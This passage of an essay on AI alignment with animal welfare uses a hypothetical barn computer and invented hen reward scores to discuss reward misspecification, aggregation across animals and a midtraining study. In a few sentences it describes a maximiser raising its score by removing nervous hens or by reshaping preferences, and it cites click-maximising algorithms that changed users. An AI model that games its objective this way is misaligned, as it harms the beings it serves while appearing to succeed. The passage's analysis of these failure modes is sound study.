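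Moret leaves open whether anyone should attempt this in practice. People who wanted a machine to serve only humans might oppose the plan, and the backlash could leave animals worse off. Narrowly missing this aim could also be worse than pursuing a more modest one. A machine that valued digital minds but misread their suffering might create vast numbers of miserable ones, and a machine whose objective had a reversed sign would pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted. With animals, the sign could be reversed even without a coding error, because recordings of a hen who seeks what she likes and a hen who seeks what she hates would look the same.

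### Three plans for a barn

The barn computer has a smaller task. Suppose it is considering three plans for one hen, and researchers have two reward functions that fit everything she has done so far. According to one, she values stepping onto litter, and according to the other, she values the time she spends there. The researchers have used weighted doors to put both on the same scale, with her present housing at 0. The scores are invented:

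| Plan | If she values stepping onto litter | If she values time on litter | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a small litter area, always open | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: many very short visits to litter | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| C: a softer floor | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The simplest way to use an inferred reward is to have an AI system maximise it. If the researchers give the computer only the reward for stepping onto litter, it picks plan B. If she actually values time on litter, she ends up 14 worse off than under plan A and 8 worse off than she is now. A closer fit to her past behaviour wouldn't have helped, because both rewards already fit it. Comparing more plans makes this kind of mistake more likely. A computer that compares thousands will tend to pick one that its reward function overrates, because overrating a plan raises its rank.

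A maximiser can also raise its score by changing the hens. In a flock of ten, eight hens might score 5 and two nervous ones −5, for an average of 3. Removing the nervous hens raises the average to 5 without making any hen's life better. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways in which people could distort a machine that follows a group's values, such as killing those who disagree, forcing them to assimilate or asking loaded questions. On a farm, breeding hens that don't mind wire would be similar to forced assimilation, and a preference test between two bad cages would be similar to a loaded question. Russell describes a similar problem on social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks have learned to make users more predictable by changing their preferences.

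Moret sees the same danger in creating new minds. If a machine had to satisfy whoever existed after it acted, it could produce huge numbers of digital minds that wanted almost nothing. Moret would have it serve those who exist when it acts, and include newcomers once they exist. On a farm, this rule would count the extrapolated wishes of this year's hens when the farmer decides how to breed next year's chicks. The chicks would be protected only if those wishes took them into account.

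The computer could instead treat each reward function as uncertain evidence about the hen. If it weights the functions equally, plan B averages 1 and plan A averages 6, so it picks A. If p is the probability that she values stepping onto litter, B's expected score is 10p − 8(1 − p), so the computer picks B only when p is above about 78%.

The recording can't determine this probability because both rewards predict the hen's past behaviour equally well. Their relative odds therefore stay where they were before anyone watched her. If the researchers give every reward on their list equal weight, the probabilities depend on how they draw up the list. For example, if it has four trivially different versions of the reward for stepping onto litter and one version of the reward for time, the stepping idea gets 80%. Plan B then comes out ahead, with an average of 6.4.

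The averages also depend on the common scale. Without the weighted doors, the researchers could divide the reward for time by ten and multiply the hen's choice consistency by ten, and the model would still predict the same choices. Plan B would then average 4.6 and plan A 3.3. But some comparisons don't need a probability or a common scale. Plan A beats plan C under both rewards, so the computer can reject C without knowing which reward is right.

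A computer that treats the reward as uncertain can also work out when another experiment is worthwhile. Suppose a trial with long and short visits would reveal which reward is right. If the two rewards are equally likely beforehand, the computer would choose B half the time, for a score of 10, and A half the time, for a score of 6. Its expected score would be 8, compared with 6 without the trial, so the trial is worth running if stress and disruption to the hen lower the score by less than 2.

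A more cautious option is to use the inferred rewards as an alarm. The computer keeps pursuing cheap eggs, but stops and calls a person whenever a plan scores below 0 under any reward on the list. Plans A and C go through, but plan B triggers the alarm. The reviewer can see that two reasonable interpretations of the hen's behaviour disagree, without assigning a probability to either, and can order a trial or drop the plan. This resembles Russell's machines that ask permission, except that someone else has to give it on the hen's behalf. The reward function has less to do here than in the other uses, because it only has to pick out the doubtful plans.

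A list of every reward that fits the animals' behaviour would include some bizarre ones that condemn harmless plans, and a farmer who got too many false alarms would soon ignore them. Somebody therefore has to shorten the list, and may remove the true reward by mistake. The reviewer may also be the farmer who saves money if the plan goes ahead. Because the scale starts from present housing, the alarm will never go off about a barn that is already bad, so the barn would also need a fixed minimum standard, such as a certain area of litter per bird.

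### Overruling the animal

All of these uses rely on what the hen chooses, and some choices are bad for the animal that makes them. Ziesche's examples are eating unhealthy food and licking or scratching wounds. Ziesche suggests that an AI system could override an animal's "less smart preferences" if it could work out the animal's long-term values.

Vets do something like this when they put a plastic cone on a dog after surgery. They know from other dogs, not from this dog's choices, that licking can open the stitches, and they remove the cone once the wound has healed. They don't claim to have discovered that the dog really wants the cone.

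Ziesche's version attributes the decision to the animal's own values, which makes it hard to check. The designers of the barn computer could defend keeping a hen indoors for life by saying that she would choose it if she understood hawks. No hen will ever understand hawks well enough to show whether this is true, and the designers could defend almost any convenient arrangement the same way. It would be better to present the decision as a judgement about her safety and give the evidence, so that others can dispute it.

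The judgement also needs numbers that can't be inferred from the hen's behaviour. Suppose an outdoor run is worth 6 units to her over a year and raises her chance of being killed by a hawk from 1% to 3%. Closing the run is better for her only if being killed is worse than losing 300 units, because 2% of 300 is 6. A hen who has never met a hawk isn't weighing that risk when she walks outside, so we can't infer from her choices whether the true figure is 30 or 3,000. A net over the run would keep hawks out, and the figure would no longer be needed. An AI system should probably look for solutions like that before it overrides anyone.

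### Why two hens' scores don't add up

The barn holds thousands of hens, and they won't all want the same thing. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining values under uncertainty from combining the views of different individuals. Averaging two possible rewards for one hen deals with uncertainty, but adding the rewards of two hens settles a conflict between them and needs a shared scale that their behaviour doesn't provide.

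Suppose the farmer can afford either litter or perches:

| | Litter | Perches |
|---|---|---|
| Brown hen | 3 | 1 |
| White hen | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Total if the white hen's rewards are ten times as large | 13 | 21 |

Multiplying the white hen's rewards by ten and dividing her choice consistency by ten doesn't change any of her predicted choices. But it changes the totals, so the computer now buys perches. No recording of either hen can show which totals are right.

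One common remedy is to rescale each hen's scores so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. Litter and perches then tie. Suppose the researchers also measure how the hens react to a barking dog. The white hen's score for the dog is −8, and the brown hen's is 1, the same as her score for perches. After rescaling, the white hen's score for litter is 0.9 instead of 0, while her score for perches stays at 1. The totals become 1.9 for litter and 1 for perches. The white hen's preference for perches over litter now counts for very little because she is so afraid of dogs.

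Giving each hen one vote avoids the problem of scale but ignores how much each hen cares. It can also leave no clear winner because every option loses to another, as Baum's 2020 paper explains using Condorcet's 1785 paradox. One hen might rank litter first, then a nest box, then perches. A second might rank the nest box first, then perches, then litter, and a third might rank perches first, then litter, then the nest box. Litter then beats the nest box by two votes to one, the nest box beats perches by the same margin, and perches beat litter. Taking account of how strongly each hen feels could resolve this, but that again requires comparing strength of feeling between hens.

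Some comparisons are still easy. If one hen is starving and another would like a higher perch, the farmer should feed the starving one first. That judgement relies on what starvation does to a bird, so it would hold whatever numbers the model had fitted. The farmer also doesn't need a shared scale to choose a plan that every hen prefers, so a barn with both litter and perches would avoid the problem if the farmer could afford it.

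The choice of which organisms have standing also affects the totals. Baum notes that if bacteria had standing, they would massively outnumber people and other large organisms. Designers can't use the fit of a reward function to decide which organisms to include, because a reward function can be fitted to very simple things, including a thermostat.

Predators and prey are a harder case, because a fox's inferred reward would put a high value on catching a hen and the hen's would put a high value on escaping. Moret expects the wishes of victims to prevail, because the desire to be free of intense suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have. That may well be true, but comparing the strength of different animals' desires requires evidence beyond their behaviour. Ziesche suggests that AI systems might help to prevent predation altogether, but acknowledges that critics of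 such interventions fear unintended ecological damage. The same paper warns of a machine that would end animals' suffering by painlessly killing them all. On a farm, a fence protects the hens without anyone having to decide how much the fox's hunger counts, though the fox will presumably eat other prey.

### Should preferences be the aim at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to building AI systems around human preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, that some values can't be put on a single scale, and that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Baum (2024) also writes of values instead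 of preferences, because the idea of a preference may be too narrow.

The argument about meaning seems weaker for a hen, who as far as anyone knows has no principles that a number would fail to capture. The argument about roles applies quite well, because a system that runs a barn has different duties towards a hen from one that only answers a shopper's question about eggs. The standard for a barn might require litter, a limit on crowding and a vet for lame birds. Inferred rewards could be part of the evidence for setting that standard.

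However, hens can't negotiate, so somebody would have to speak for them, and that person might have the biases Ziesche wanted to avoid by using raw data. Baum (2020) calls this measurement by proxy, and points out that someone then has to choose the proxies and decide how to measure their views.

Human proxies and inferred rewards tend to go wrong for different reasons, so each can help to check the other. A farmer who saves money by using wire floors has a motive to say that hens don't mind them. That motive doesn't bias the hens' choices, although their choices may reflect the pen he built. If he says the hens are content but they regularly push open a 2 kg door to get off the wire, he should have to explain why, and he may have a good explanation, such as an outbreak of parasites in the litter.

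### What developers do now

Very few AI systems have objectives that include inferred animal rewards. According to Baum (2024), working AI systems that combine the values of several individuals are uncommon and mainly for research. Most developers, if they shape how a model treats animals at all, do so through written guidance and training text.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how the company wants them to think and behave. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because Claude is trained on human text, so its ideas about hens would start from what people have written about them. The constitution covers mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A model built to run barns could be one of them.

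Whoever writes guidance for an AI must also choose how specific to make it. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* arranges possible targets from broad principles, such as compassion and fairness, to specific outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat. According to the paper, readers will probably become less certain as the targets become more specific. A broad instruction to be compassionate wouldn't help the barn computer choose between plans A and B, because the plans give the hen different things and the computer has no information about which she wants. An inferred reward could supply some of that information.

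Training can change how compassionately a model writes about animals, at least for a while. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They trained one copy on about 3,000 documents written by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the style of institutional reports. The documents linked being a helpful and harmless AI assistant with compassion for animals. They trained the other copy on questions with compassionate answers. They then gave each copy 26 questions about topics such as farming, research and city planning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also marked the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful alternatives.

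Brazilek and Tidmarsh then continued training both copies on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Further training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The large initial advantage disappeared after 5,000 further examples. Part of the advantage may have come from the amount of text, since the copy trained on documents had about 27 times as much relevant material. The study used only one model, and nobody has yet checked the marking against human experts. In a separate comparison, training on documents about animals raised the model's scores for compassion towards people more than training on documents about urban density did, even though the animal documents never mentioned people.

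People chose the experiment's message rather than inferring it from animals' behaviour, and the same language model wrote the message up and marked the results. None of the criteria compares an answer with what an animal has chosen, so a model could score 100% and still recommend a floor that hens don't like.
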